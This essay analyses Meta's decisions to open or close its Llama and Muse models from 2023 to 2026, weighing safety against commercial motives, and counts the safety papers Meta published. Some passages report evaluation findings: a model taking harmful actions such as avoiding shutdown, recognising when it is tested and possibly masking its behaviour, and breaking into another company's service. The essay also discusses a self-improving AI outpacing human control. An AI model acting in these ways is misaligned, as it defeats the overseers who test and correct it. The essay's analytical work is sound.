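LeCun has told the story more than once, and the details vary. In 2024 he quoted Zuckerberg as ending the debate with "Okay, we're just going to do it." At the Paris conference in 2026, according to French Tech Journal, he said Zuckerberg announced that Meta would open Llama 2 and then added "Tell me how." There he named Bosworth as his ally, rather than Pineau. The accounts are compatible, since Bosworth and Pineau could both have supported him.

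Another of LeCun's accounts gives him a larger part than the other versions do, and is harder to reconcile with them. In Windows Central's summary of an interview with the Financial Times, Zuckerberg asked LeCun after ChatGPT's launch to develop a language model, and LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open source and free. In the New York Times reconstruction, LeCun urged Zuckerberg to compete, and the Paris team already had a nearly finished model. The LLaMA that Meta then offered was free but hardly open, since outsiders had to apply for it and could not use it commercially. Perhaps LeCun set the condition and Meta took until July to meet it, or perhaps, three years later, he ran several conversations together.

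Meta's leaders had a real debate over Llama 2, and Zuckerberg settled it. LeCun's account has some support on this point. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, told Goldman that Zuckerberg consulted everybody who was "for, anti, or in the middle". The New York Times had reported in May 2023, before the outcome was known, that Zuckerberg was holding weekly meetings on AI with his executives. It is less certain which argument persuaded him, because the people who have described the debate under their own names either belonged to the winning side or went on to build the product.

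In June 2023, a month before releasing a model, Zuckerberg answered critics of open models at an internal meeting and on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that existing systems were limited and that Google and OpenAI had much larger models. He added that Meta would have to reconsider if AI reached superintelligence, according to The Decoder. He was skeptical about the risk from the models of 2023, and he could decide to release them without sharing LeCun's much broader skepticism.

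Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for research and commercial use, under a licence whose conditions mostly concerned competitors. Besides the clause about companies with 700 million users, the licence barred the use of Llama 2 to improve other large language models (Fortune, 2023). David Evan Harris, the former Meta research manager, told GZERO Media that only the threat of a lawsuit backed such terms. That threat may well deter Google, but probably not a fraudster whom Meta cannot find.

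Meta answered the objection about misuse mainly by pointing to its testing. Clegg said that 350 people had spent several months looking for problems in Llama 2, according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023). He claimed that the model was safer than any other large language model on the internet. If "several months" is accurate, the work began before the senators wrote, so their letter did not prompt it. Either the objectors or Meta's experience with Galactica had apparently changed how the company prepared a release, but the objectors had not stopped the release.

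### Voicebox, the model Meta kept

A month before it released Llama 2, Meta declined to release Voicebox, a speech model that can imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording and read any text in it. On 16 June 2023, the company published a research paper and audio samples but withheld the model and its code "because of the potential risks of misuse" (*Introducing Voicebox*, 2023). Its researchers had also built a classifier that distinguishes real recordings from Voicebox's output.

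The main concern about a voice-cloning program is fraud, not human extinction. A criminal could ring someone's parents in their child's voice and ask for money, which is close to the example the senators had used ten days earlier. They had asked Meta to reply by 15 June, the day before the announcement, though the timing may be a coincidence. Meta did take some harms seriously, since it held back a model over fraud and impersonation while its chief AI scientist was ridiculing the idea of extinction.

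Meta withheld Voicebox but released Llama 2, although people can also use a language model for fraud. Several differences could explain this. Voice cloning has a lower ratio of innocent uses to dangerous ones, and it works on victims who would never fall for a badly written email. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had withheld its own voice model, VALL-E, for similar reasons. Withholding Voicebox therefore put Meta at little competitive disadvantage, whereas Llama 2 was the centre of its attempt to catch up with OpenAI. No one has reported who made the decision about Voicebox or whether the question reached Zuckerberg.

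Meta seems to have weighed the risk of misuse against the gain from release, and to have chosen caution when the gain was small. Its leaders' belief that catastrophe was unlikely would have affected that choice only for a model whose worst possible misuse was much worse than fraud, and in 2023 they did not think they had one.

### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

By November 2023 Meta's executives were no longer worried, at least in public, about giving away models they might have sold. One said there was "really no commercial downside" to sharing them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says There’s Been No Downside to Sharing AI Technology* (2023). On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters and outperformed the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic on some benchmarks, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*.

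Zuckerberg published a long letter the same day, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), critics replied that Meta had embraced openness because it came late to AI and wanted to open up the competition. This motive fits what LeCun had told Zuckerberg in January 2023, but it explains the release of Llama 3.1 less well, because Meta had largely caught up by then.

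Zuckerberg's main arguments divide fairly clearly into reasons why openness is good for Meta and reasons why it is safe or good for the world. The last column of the table gives a judgement of how much of each argument would still hold if he had thought a catastrophe likely.

| Zuckerberg's argument | Kind | If he had thought catastrophe likely |
|---|---|---|
| Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system | Business | A reason to build a model, but not to publish it |
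| Publishing Llama does not undercut Meta's revenue | Business | True, but no reason to run the risk |
| Outsiders will improve Llama and may make it the standard | Business | True, but some would improve its dangerous abilities |
| More eyes on a system make accidents less likely | Safety | Much weaker |
| Models add little to what a search engine can find | Safety | Sound for a model that passes a test, but not for its successors |
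| Large institutions with more computing power can check small bad actors | Safety | Depends on defence being easier than attack |
| Hostile states would steal closed models anyway | Safety | A reason to improve security |
| Open models stop power from gathering in a few hands | Safety and politics | Possibly stronger |

Meta's business reasons for opening its models would still hold if AI posed a catastrophic risk, but they would no longer be enough to justify doing so. The most important was avoiding dependence on a competitor, given how Meta's leaders felt about Apple, and Meta could have mostly avoided that dependence by building Llama and keeping it closed.

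Zuckerberg's argument about accidents is the most ambitious of the safety arguments, because he applied it to most of the "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" as well as to everyday faults. He reasoned that open software has historically been more secure because many people can inspect it. But someone who finds a hole in an open program can usually read the code and fix it, whereas nobody can read a language model's weights that way. Even when a fix exists, anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. A chief executive who feared loss of control might still have wanted outside researchers to study his model, but he would have looked for a way to limit access to them. Meta had tried that with LLaMA, but the restriction failed within about a week.

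The comparison with search engines is much better. Zuckerberg wrote that, since a model learns from information already on the internet, the starting point should be whether it can help people do more harm than they could with what they can quickly find on Google. Meta could test for this difference, called uplift. Even someone who expected disaster from the models of 2030 could have accepted that this was the right question to ask about a model in 2024. Platformer wrote that the argument was sound "today", when models did little more than repeat their training data, but doubted that it would hold once they could reason and carry out complex plans.

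Whether Zuckerberg's argument about power favors publishing depends on the catastrophe one fears. Fear that one company or government will control a superintelligence is a reason to publish, but publishing makes things worse if the danger is that nobody controls it or that one person in a million uses it to start a pandemic. He acknowledged in the letter that individuals might one day use AI to invent new harms, and he expected larger, better-resourced institutions to keep them in check. That is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find their weak points first. It is much less plausible for a pathogen, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute however good the defenders' model is.

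Even if Zuckerberg had been alarmed about the future, he could still have released Llama 3.1 and endorsed roughly half of the letter. But he could hardly have made openness a general principle for increasingly powerful models.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advised the United Nations on AI, called the idea irresponsible and "really very scary", according to GZERO Media. The word "responsibly" left Zuckerberg room to withhold a model, and he was a little more specific that April on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said Meta had not committed to releasing everything and would hold a model back if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible. He also said the economics would be trickier if the model itself became the product.

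He therefore had two conditions for closing a model, one about danger and one about money. He had stated the first in much the same form since June 2023, but he did not say which abilities would count as dangerous, who would measure them or what result would lead him to close a model. Llama 3.1 did not test whether he would act on this condition, because by Meta's own measurements the model did not come close to meeting it.

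### What Meta tested before releasing Llama 3.1

Meta ran several experiments on whether Llama 3.1 405B would help attackers. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the ones on hacking. The researchers recruited 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half in technical jobs but without that expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour trying to break into a practice system using ordinary web searches, then another hour on a different system of similar difficulty, this time with the model as well. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each volunteer completed, from scouting the network to gaining full privileges.

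| With the model, compared with without it | Phases completed | Time per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22 per cent more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6 per cent fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. The volunteers varied so much that either could easily have arisen by chance. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent, and acknowledged that a study like theirs could detect only large effects. The experiment therefore could not show whether the 22 per cent difference was real. If it was, it would matter a good deal for a model that millions of people can download.

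The result is harder to interpret because everyone did the unaided task first. Practice would have made the model look more useful than it was. But some volunteers were short of time in the second hour, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have made the model look less useful. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

The researchers also let Llama attack a Windows server by itself in 85 runs. It found open ports and sometimes spotted a weakness, but every attempt to exploit one failed. The researchers did not try elaborate prompting, extra training or better tools, and they said skilled attackers who did might be more successful. This is a serious gap for an open model, because anyone who has the weights can keep trying such improvements for years, with tools developed after its release.

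In a test of personalised phishing, four human graders gave Llama 3.1 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 2.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Wan and colleagues inferred that Llama was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models the public could already use. But Llama could still pose a greater risk without being more persuasive, because OpenAI can close a phisher's account. Meta recommended a protective filter called Llama Guard 3, but whoever runs the model can choose not to use it.

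The chemical and biological study was better designed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent. Team members had either no formal training or a moderate amount. Control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 models with web search, code execution and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists then scored each plan for accuracy, detail, avoiding detection and likelihood of success, and resolved their disagreements through a structured process.

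Llama made no significant difference to the scores, either across all teams or for any individual model size or weapon type. The researchers judged the risk from release to be low. They had checked in advance that the sample was large enough, but Meta did not publish the number of teams or the scores, so outsiders can't work out how large an effect the study might have missed. A written plan is also only part of an attack. Llama could have failed to improve the plans but still helped someone in a laboratory when an experiment went wrong, or the reverse.

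Both studies measured what Zuckerberg had proposed in his letter, the harm a model adds to what people can find online. The results probably did not decide whether Meta released the model. Zuckerberg had announced in January that he meant to open far more capable systems than this one, and Meta had already released smaller Llama 3 models in April. Meta also had not published what test result would stop the release. But six-hour exercises with specialist graders are expensive, and a company that only wanted something reassuring to publish could have done much less. If teams with Llama had written dramatically better plans, Meta's lawyers, at least, would have had a new concern to raise. The tests were probably a real check that Meta expected to pass.

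### Applying the five tests

When Zuckerberg approved LLaMA in January 2023, the reported arguments were about catching up with OpenAI and who would take the blame. His statement that existing models were too limited to worry about came in June. It could have influenced the release of Llama 2, but it is not evidence about the first release. The uplift results came later, after he had publicly committed to openness.

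The insiders describe an argument about speed, money, law and ordinary misuse. In Paris in 2026, LeCun told the Llama 2 story in the same conversation in which he attacked people who would block AI because they consider it dangerous. It would have suited him to say that he had talked Zuckerberg out of such fears, but he made no such claim in French Tech Journal's account. This suggests that those fears were not a major part of the argument.

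There is also no report of a dissenter who raised extinction or loss of control, so those who wanted to open Llama 2 did not need skepticism about catastrophe to win. That skepticism may have had an effect earlier, by keeping the subject off the agenda or by discouraging worried people from joining the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work, told Goldman that he did not think it appropriate to "keep releasing ever more powerful versions", but he had left the company long before. Inside Meta, only Zuckerberg could have made that objection matter. His view of the risk was not why he opened Llama 2, but a different view might have stopped him, as one would expect of a permissive cause.

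Comparisons with other companies add little, because their interests and stated fears favored the same decisions. Google's Zoubin Ghahramani said that his company wanted to think more carefully about misuse before sharing code, while a Google engineer was warning colleagues that the company could lose its lead to open models. Microsoft is a more useful comparison because it supported both closed and open models. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, whose best models were closed, and it was Meta's partner in releasing Llama 2, but it did not release its own voice model. Its leaders' opinions about extinction can't explain all of these decisions as commercial interest and ordinary caution can.

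From July 2023 to the end of 2024, Meta kept to the policy it had adopted with Llama 2, but its defence of that policy changed. Clegg called the models "quite stupid" in 2023. Nobody could plausibly say that of Llama 3.1, and Meta now argued that the model gave attackers no significant help. In November 2024 Reuters reported that China's army had built military applications on an early Llama. Hays (2024) reports in *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'* that Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, was asked about safety at a conference a month later and talked about the benefits of openness instead. Since Meta kept the policy while its defence changed, the defence was probably not its reason for keeping it. However, Zuckerberg believed throughout the period that Meta had not yet built a dangerous model, and by 2024 he had some evidence for this. Meta's commercial position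 had not changed much either, since it still earned almost nothing by selling access to its models.

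## Why Meta closed its best models in 2025 and reopened some in 2026

Zuckerberg had two conditions for closing a model, one about danger and one about money, and until 2025 he never had to act on either. Over the next eighteen months, with Zuckerberg still in charge, Meta closed its best models and then opened one of them again. If Meta had kept its models open because its leaders doubted catastrophic risk, it should have closed them when those doubts weakened or the models became frightening. If it had kept them open for commercial advantage, it should have closed them when openness stopped helping its business and reopened them when openness helped again.

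### Llama 4 and Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Many developers were disappointed. Meta had entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation on a popular leaderboard, where it ranked far above the downloadable version. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings as "middling".

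By June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, people were saying that Meta could not keep pace with open competitors such as China's DeepSeek, which, like Meta, published its models' weights. Zuckerberg had hoped the industry would standardise on Llama, but developers had little reason to do that once a better model was also free.

Meta never released Behemoth. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had finished training it but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Wang and a few other senior members of the new superintelligence lab had discussed dropping it and building a closed model instead. The talks were preliminary, and any change needed Zuckerberg's approval. A Meta spokesman said the company's position on open source had not changed and that it would keep training a mix of open and closed models.

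Meta would not have held back a disappointing model for being too powerful. Wang's group may have worried about later models, but the company had no alarming test result when the group began to discuss closing Meta's models. The group also had ordinary reasons to consider a change, because Meta's last open release had embarrassed the company and many of the new researchers were used to secrecy. Zuckerberg would have heard their views often. Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab* describes a visit that September, when the core research group of a couple of dozen people sat next to his desk.

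### The letter of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight, that it would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

He had said much the same since June 2023, but he now expected superintelligence sooner. Skepticism like Clegg's, which was about the models of the day, stops applying as models improve, even if the person who holds it changes their mind about nothing else. LeCun's skepticism didn't depend on how good the current models were, because he thought language models could never reach superintelligence.

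On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg told analysts that his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never opened everything it made. He said Meta would hold some models back partly for safety as superintelligence approached. He also said models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He described the size problem as already happening and the safety problem as still ahead. His mention of competitors suggests that safety was not the only reason for the closure.

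### A closed model from a company that was behind

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 but did not release its weights. Meta presented it in *Introducing Muse Spark* as the first of a new family of models that could reason, use tools and coordinate several agents. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model led on some health and image benchmarks but lagged in coding and agentic work. Ars Technica reported that Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

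Meta has not always opened its models when it needed to catch up. Its weak position was a reason to publish them in 2023, but in April 2026 it published none, even though it was still behind in the areas that mattered most commercially.

Lost sales don't explain the closure well either. At launch, Muse Spark was available only inside Meta's own products and developers could not pay for access, so publishing the weights would not have cost Meta any existing income, though Meta may already have been planning the paid service it later offered. Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors fits the April 2026 decision better than concern about revenue does, because Meta had just rebuilt its whole method of making models at enormous expense and competitors could have learned from the result.

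Safety is the other possible reason, and the evidence on it is unusually detailed. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, covers three kinds of catastrophe. Wang, as chief AI officer, and Meta's director of alignment and risk were the key people deciding whether the model had crossed a risk threshold.

#### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta judged Muse Spark without safeguards to be "high risk" in this domain. Under Meta's rules, this meant that releasing the model could substantially contribute to an attack scenario, for instance by helping a small group of moderately skilled people succeed at complex laboratory work. Meta could not rule this out, though it did not show that the model would do it. The model scored well above human experts on biological knowledge and on troubleshooting laboratory work. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols,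 it scored 87.3 per cent, compared with 77.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 89.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Meta also tested the model on "bottlenecks", its term for the difficult stages of a real attack, and compared it with three unnamed open-weights models.

| Bottleneck test (higher means more capable) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
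| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that a model should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already get. By April 2026 they could already get model A, which matched Muse Spark on one set of tests, beat it on another and trailed it on chemistry. By the 2024 standard, publishing Muse Spark would have added some risk in chemistry and perhaps very little in biology. If Meta closed it over these results, it was applying a stricter standard than before. There are good reasons to do so. Under the 2024 standard every laboratory can excuse its own release by pointing to another's, and a second dangerous model makes it easier for people to find one that suits them.

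After adding safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The finished system refused 98.0 per cent of one set of dangerous biology questions, against 75.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 per cent for Gemini. The comparison somewhat favours Meta, because it tested its own complete product but reached its competitors' models through developer interfaces, without any extra filters their consumer apps have. Meta also monitored users for persistent attempts at misuse, but that monitoring would not cover downloaded copies of the model.

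#### Hacking and loss of control

Meta rated the risk of cyberattacks using Muse Spark "moderate or lower", mostly because the model was not very good at them. It solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges in a standard hacking test on its first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark scored zero in ten more realistic scenarios. The deployed system also refused more than 99 per cent of the most serious requests.

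Loss of control got the same rating, again largely because Muse Spark wasn't capable enough. On a test of building machine-learning systems, it scored 15.8, compared with 18.6 for GPT-5.4 and 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Claude seemed to have memorized some of the winning answers. Muse Spark also struggled to pursue a hidden aim without doing noticeably worse on its main task.

Muse Spark's behaviour was less reassuring. It took harmful actions 47.7 per cent of the time in tests that tempt a model to do harm, for instance to avoid its own shutdown. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Gemini did slightly more often than Muse Spark. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being evaluated more often than any other model the group had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Meta looked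 for this effect in 20 evaluations and found it in three, none of which tested dangerous abilities. It acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make all the results look believable, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

By April 2026, Meta had a model that it thought might help someone make a weapon. It considered the model harmless in the other two domains, mainly because the model was weak.

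### "Not suitable for open sourcing"

In May 2026 Wang said safety checks had made Muse Spark "not suitable for open sourcing". He gave his first interview about the model that month, in Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026).

The test results largely support him. Anyone with the weights can remove a model's refusals, so for an open release the rating without safeguards is close to the one that matters. That rating was "high risk", which nobody had been able to say of Llama 3.1.

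But the tests can't have been the original reason for keeping the model closed. Meta did not test what would happen if somebody retrained Muse Spark for harmful purposes, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons until a future release required one. So the testers had planned for a closed release before they finished testing. Wang's group had been discussing a closed model nine months earlier, before there was a Muse Spark to test.

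Both accounts may be true. Meta could have leaned towards a closed model for commercial reasons, tested it as one, and then found something that would have made an open release hard to defend. In that case, the safety finding would have stopped Meta from returning to open releases, though it wasn't why Meta had moved away from them. The finding might also have made no difference, if Meta would never have released the first Muse Spark openly anyway.

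In July, Meta (2026) again rated the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. Loss of control stayed in the lower category both before and after safeguards. Meta had a price list by then, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg calling other laboratories' pricing "very extreme", with very high margins. It also points out that Meta could subsidise a cheaper model from its advertising.

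### The essay and the promise of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg published his essay *The Future is for Everyone* and Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open model in its Muse family. Glimmer was small enough to run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Days earlier, the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page had recorded a report that a Meta model broke into another company's service during a security test.

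Meta's promise to give away Muse Spark 1.2 was much bolder than its promise to do so with Glimmer. Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's best model at the time, and Wang had called an earlier version unsuitable three months before the offer. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, developers could use it only through Meta's paid service or its programming tool, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*.

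#### Safety through a balance of power

The essay contains Zuckerberg's fullest argument that wide access to AI is safe. He begins with alignment, arguing that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to prefer some people's values to others' and could not be good to everyone. He concludes that the aim should be to give everyone a system that serves them, rather than to perfect one trustworthy system, so that people and institutions keep each other in check as they do in a democracy.

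He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but he thinks trials would be fairer than they are now if everybody had one. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, and repeats his 2024 argument that better-resourced defenders can keep criminals in check.

Biology is harder, and he partly admits it. He says there are few precedents for judging the danger, and that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but these have rarely caused a serious problem. He would control physical materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. This plan is workable for a closed model but weak for an open one, because the weights would already be on thousands of computers by the time the first example appeared.

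Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, raised a more basic objection to the argument. He asked what made Meta think that anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The lawyers check each other only if each works for a client. If nobody can make a superintelligence obey, distributing it widely produces many disobedient ones, which may have more in common with each other than with the people they supposedly serve.

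Zuckerberg replies that people won't trust an agent with their private affairs unless it acts in their interests, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, alignment with individuals will have been solved. This conclusion seems hasty, because people adopt products for many reasons, and an agent that behaves well while it is weak and closely watched may behave differently once it is more powerful and less closely watched. Meta's own testers had just described a model that often detected when it was being tested. Still, the reply has some merit, since billions of users would find many failures that a laboratory misses, and they could switch to competing agents.

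He also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same computing power. Such a system could overpower everyone else combined while running on a small fraction of the world's chips. He proposes that people direct the "significant majority" of computing power towards their own goals, leaving enough for self-improvement to stay competitive.

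By Zuckerberg's own figure, having most of the computing power is nowhere near enough. Suppose people keep 90 per cent of the chips and a self-improving system gets 10 per cent. If the system is 100 times as efficient and its methods aren't shared, it has the equivalent of 1,000 units of computing against people's 90, about eleven times as much. Even with 1 per cent of the chips, it would roughly match everyone else. The remedy works only if the improvements spread quickly to everybody's agents. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, which suggests the improvements could spread, but he also says that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, so that may be too slow.

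Zuckerberg's argument for putting superintelligence in everyone's hands hardly requires open weights, because a free agent on Meta's servers would also do that, at least while Meta chose to provide it. He did write that the most dangerous course was for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, but a company that sells access is not quite doing that. He promised to release only "some" models as open source, and said Meta was resuming because Meta Superintelligence Labs was up and running. In his July 2024 letter he had called open source the path forward, but by August 2026 he treated it as one of several ways to distribute models, which left him free to close any he liked.

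Zuckerberg also used the essay to ask Washington to loosen restrictions on training data and distillation so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones. Nolan thought Meta might be returning to open source to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and expected Meta to hope that the move would bring political support.

### What Meta then released

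Meta kept its promise, but later and under changed circumstances. On 2 September it launched Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model so far. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3 but still planned to publish those of 1.2. Wang called the new model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of every Chinese model.

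Meta then launched Muse Wonder, a larger closed model, on 12 October. The company said in the announcement that it had trained the model at its new Prometheus data centre and would soon bring it to the consumer agent, starting with subscribers.

Three days later Meta published the weights it had promised, under the name Muse Spark Open. The model was version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. The licence restricts commercial use, though many developers can use the model free. It had been Meta's best model when the company announced the plan in August, but Meta had launched two better ones by the time it released the weights.

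The safety changes are hard to judge. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's revised framework. Meta promised a full evaluation report soon. The announcement does not state how well the added training would withstand attempts to remove it. Meta had left out that test in April, and it is the most important one for an open model. The same announcement explains how to retrain the model with Meta's tools. Retraining a model this large is expensive, which will stop most people, but only one group needs to do it and share the result.

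Both earlier versions that Meta reported on had been "high risk" before safeguards, and 1.2 was presumably at least as capable. So either Meta believed it had built durable safeguards into the weights, or it had become willing to accept more risk. It may also have reasoned that other open models were now so strong that one more made little difference. The rankings in Lambert (2026), *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, would have supported that reasoning. Lambert rated Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin but still behind Chinese ones, including some released in July and August. Excluding it and another new American model, he counted more than twenty Chinese open models better than the best Western one.

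Explaining the new policy that month, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted the centre of that work to stay in the United States, but he was happy for Chinese developers to use Meta's model. Someone who believed that the weights were a serious danger would probably have worried more about where they went.

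### Which explanation predicted what

At least five things changed between the spring of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Wang's team replaced the people in charge of Meta's models, and LeCun left. Meta fell behind and then largely caught up. It now had paid services to protect and a new reason to attract attention with free models. Its models became capable enough to worry its own testers. European law also became more important.

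The law is the weakest explanation for the reopening. The European Union's AI Act frees open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson connected Muse Spark Open with that exemption. But Constantin pointed out that the exemption excludes models classed as posing systemic risk, which usually include the most advanced ones. A licence with commercial restrictions is also hard to call open source. The exemption may have been useful for Muse Glimmer, which Kitson describes as having 30 billion parameters and a standard open-source licence, but it gave Meta no reason to publish a model as large as Muse Spark 1.2.

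We can compare each step with three other explanations. "Danger" means Meta closes models it thinks could cause a catastrophe. "Protecting the best" means it withholds whatever is most valuable to sell or to hide from competitors. "Catching up" means it opens models when it is behind.

| Step | Danger | Protecting the best | Catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of a closed model, July 2025 | Wrong, unless about future models | Right | Wrong |
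| Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Right | Right about know-how, not about sales | Wrong |
| Muse Glimmer opened, August 2026 | Right, if it was too weak to worry about | Right | Right |
| Weights of 1.2 promised while it was the best model, August 2026 | Wrong, unless safeguards hold | Wrong | Right |
| No decision on 1.3, September 2026 | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
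| Muse Wonder closed, October 2026 | Right | Right | Right, since Meta had largely caught up |
| Weights of 1.2 released, October 2026 | Wrong, unless safeguards hold | Right, since two better models existed | Right, among open models |

The explanation that Meta was protecting its best models fits the evidence well overall. The one clear exception is the August promise, which Meta did not carry out until it had something better to sell. The explanation that Meta was trying to catch up fits the return to open weights but not the decisions of 2025 and early 2026. Concern about danger fits the two most prominent closures. Muse Spark 1.2 is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the extra safety training may be better than Meta has so far shown.

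The dates of Meta's decisions can't show whether safety or profit motivated them, and more precise dates wouldn't help. A more capable model is usually both more dangerous and more valuable, so a company worried about safety and a company protecting its profits would close the same models. Separating the two motives would require a model that was dangerous but commercially worthless, or valuable but harmless. The first Muse Spark comes closest to being dangerous but worthless, since it was "high risk" and earned nothing from developers, and Meta kept it closed. That slightly favours the safety explanation, but Meta still had reason to hide the model's design from competitors. Muse Spark 1.2 was probably just as dangerous without safeguards and did earn money, yet Meta opened it.

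The changes also had a common origin in Zuckerberg's decision, in the summer of 2025, to spend whatever it took to catch up. That decision led Meta to bring in Wang, sideline LeCun and build more capable models, which it then needed to earn money from. An outsider can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the beliefs, because both arrived with the same people in the same months. Zuckerberg's own stated belief barely changed, and his condition about danger stayed as vague as it was in 2023.

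In 2026, at least, Meta did not need LeCun there arguing that catastrophic risk was imaginary in order to release an open model. It went back to publishing the weights of a large model more than half a year after he left, under a chief AI officer who took that risk seriously.

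## How much alignment research Meta did, and why

Someone has to decide whether to publish a model, usually by a particular date, but a company can do no alignment research for years without anyone deciding against it, as long as no one in charge asks for it. There is therefore no known argument over alignment research at Meta like the one over Llama 2, which had weekly calls and winners and losers. The evidence is mostly lists of papers, changes to the organisation and what Meta's leaders expected of the future.

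### Counting papers and people

The most useful count of companies' published research is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers January 2023 through May 2026.

| Safety papers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
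| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Meta wrote about 7 per cent of the four companies' alignment papers. It still wrote more than any other company on the list outside the leading three. Alibaba had four papers, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had none.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a tracking site called AI Lab Watch, compiled most of the list, and the institute's staff extended it from July 2025. They included work that might plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from systems that don't do what people intend. This covers interpretability (trying to work out what is happening inside a model), scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check) and tests for dangerous abilities. They left out papers on hallucination, papers on making models more capable and the reports that accompany new models.

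Such a list depends on judgement. It includes nothing from Meta for 2023, although Meta published a benchmark that December of how readily models help with cyberattacks. A more generous compiler would have counted a few more Meta papers, but hardly the nineteen more Meta would need to match OpenAI.

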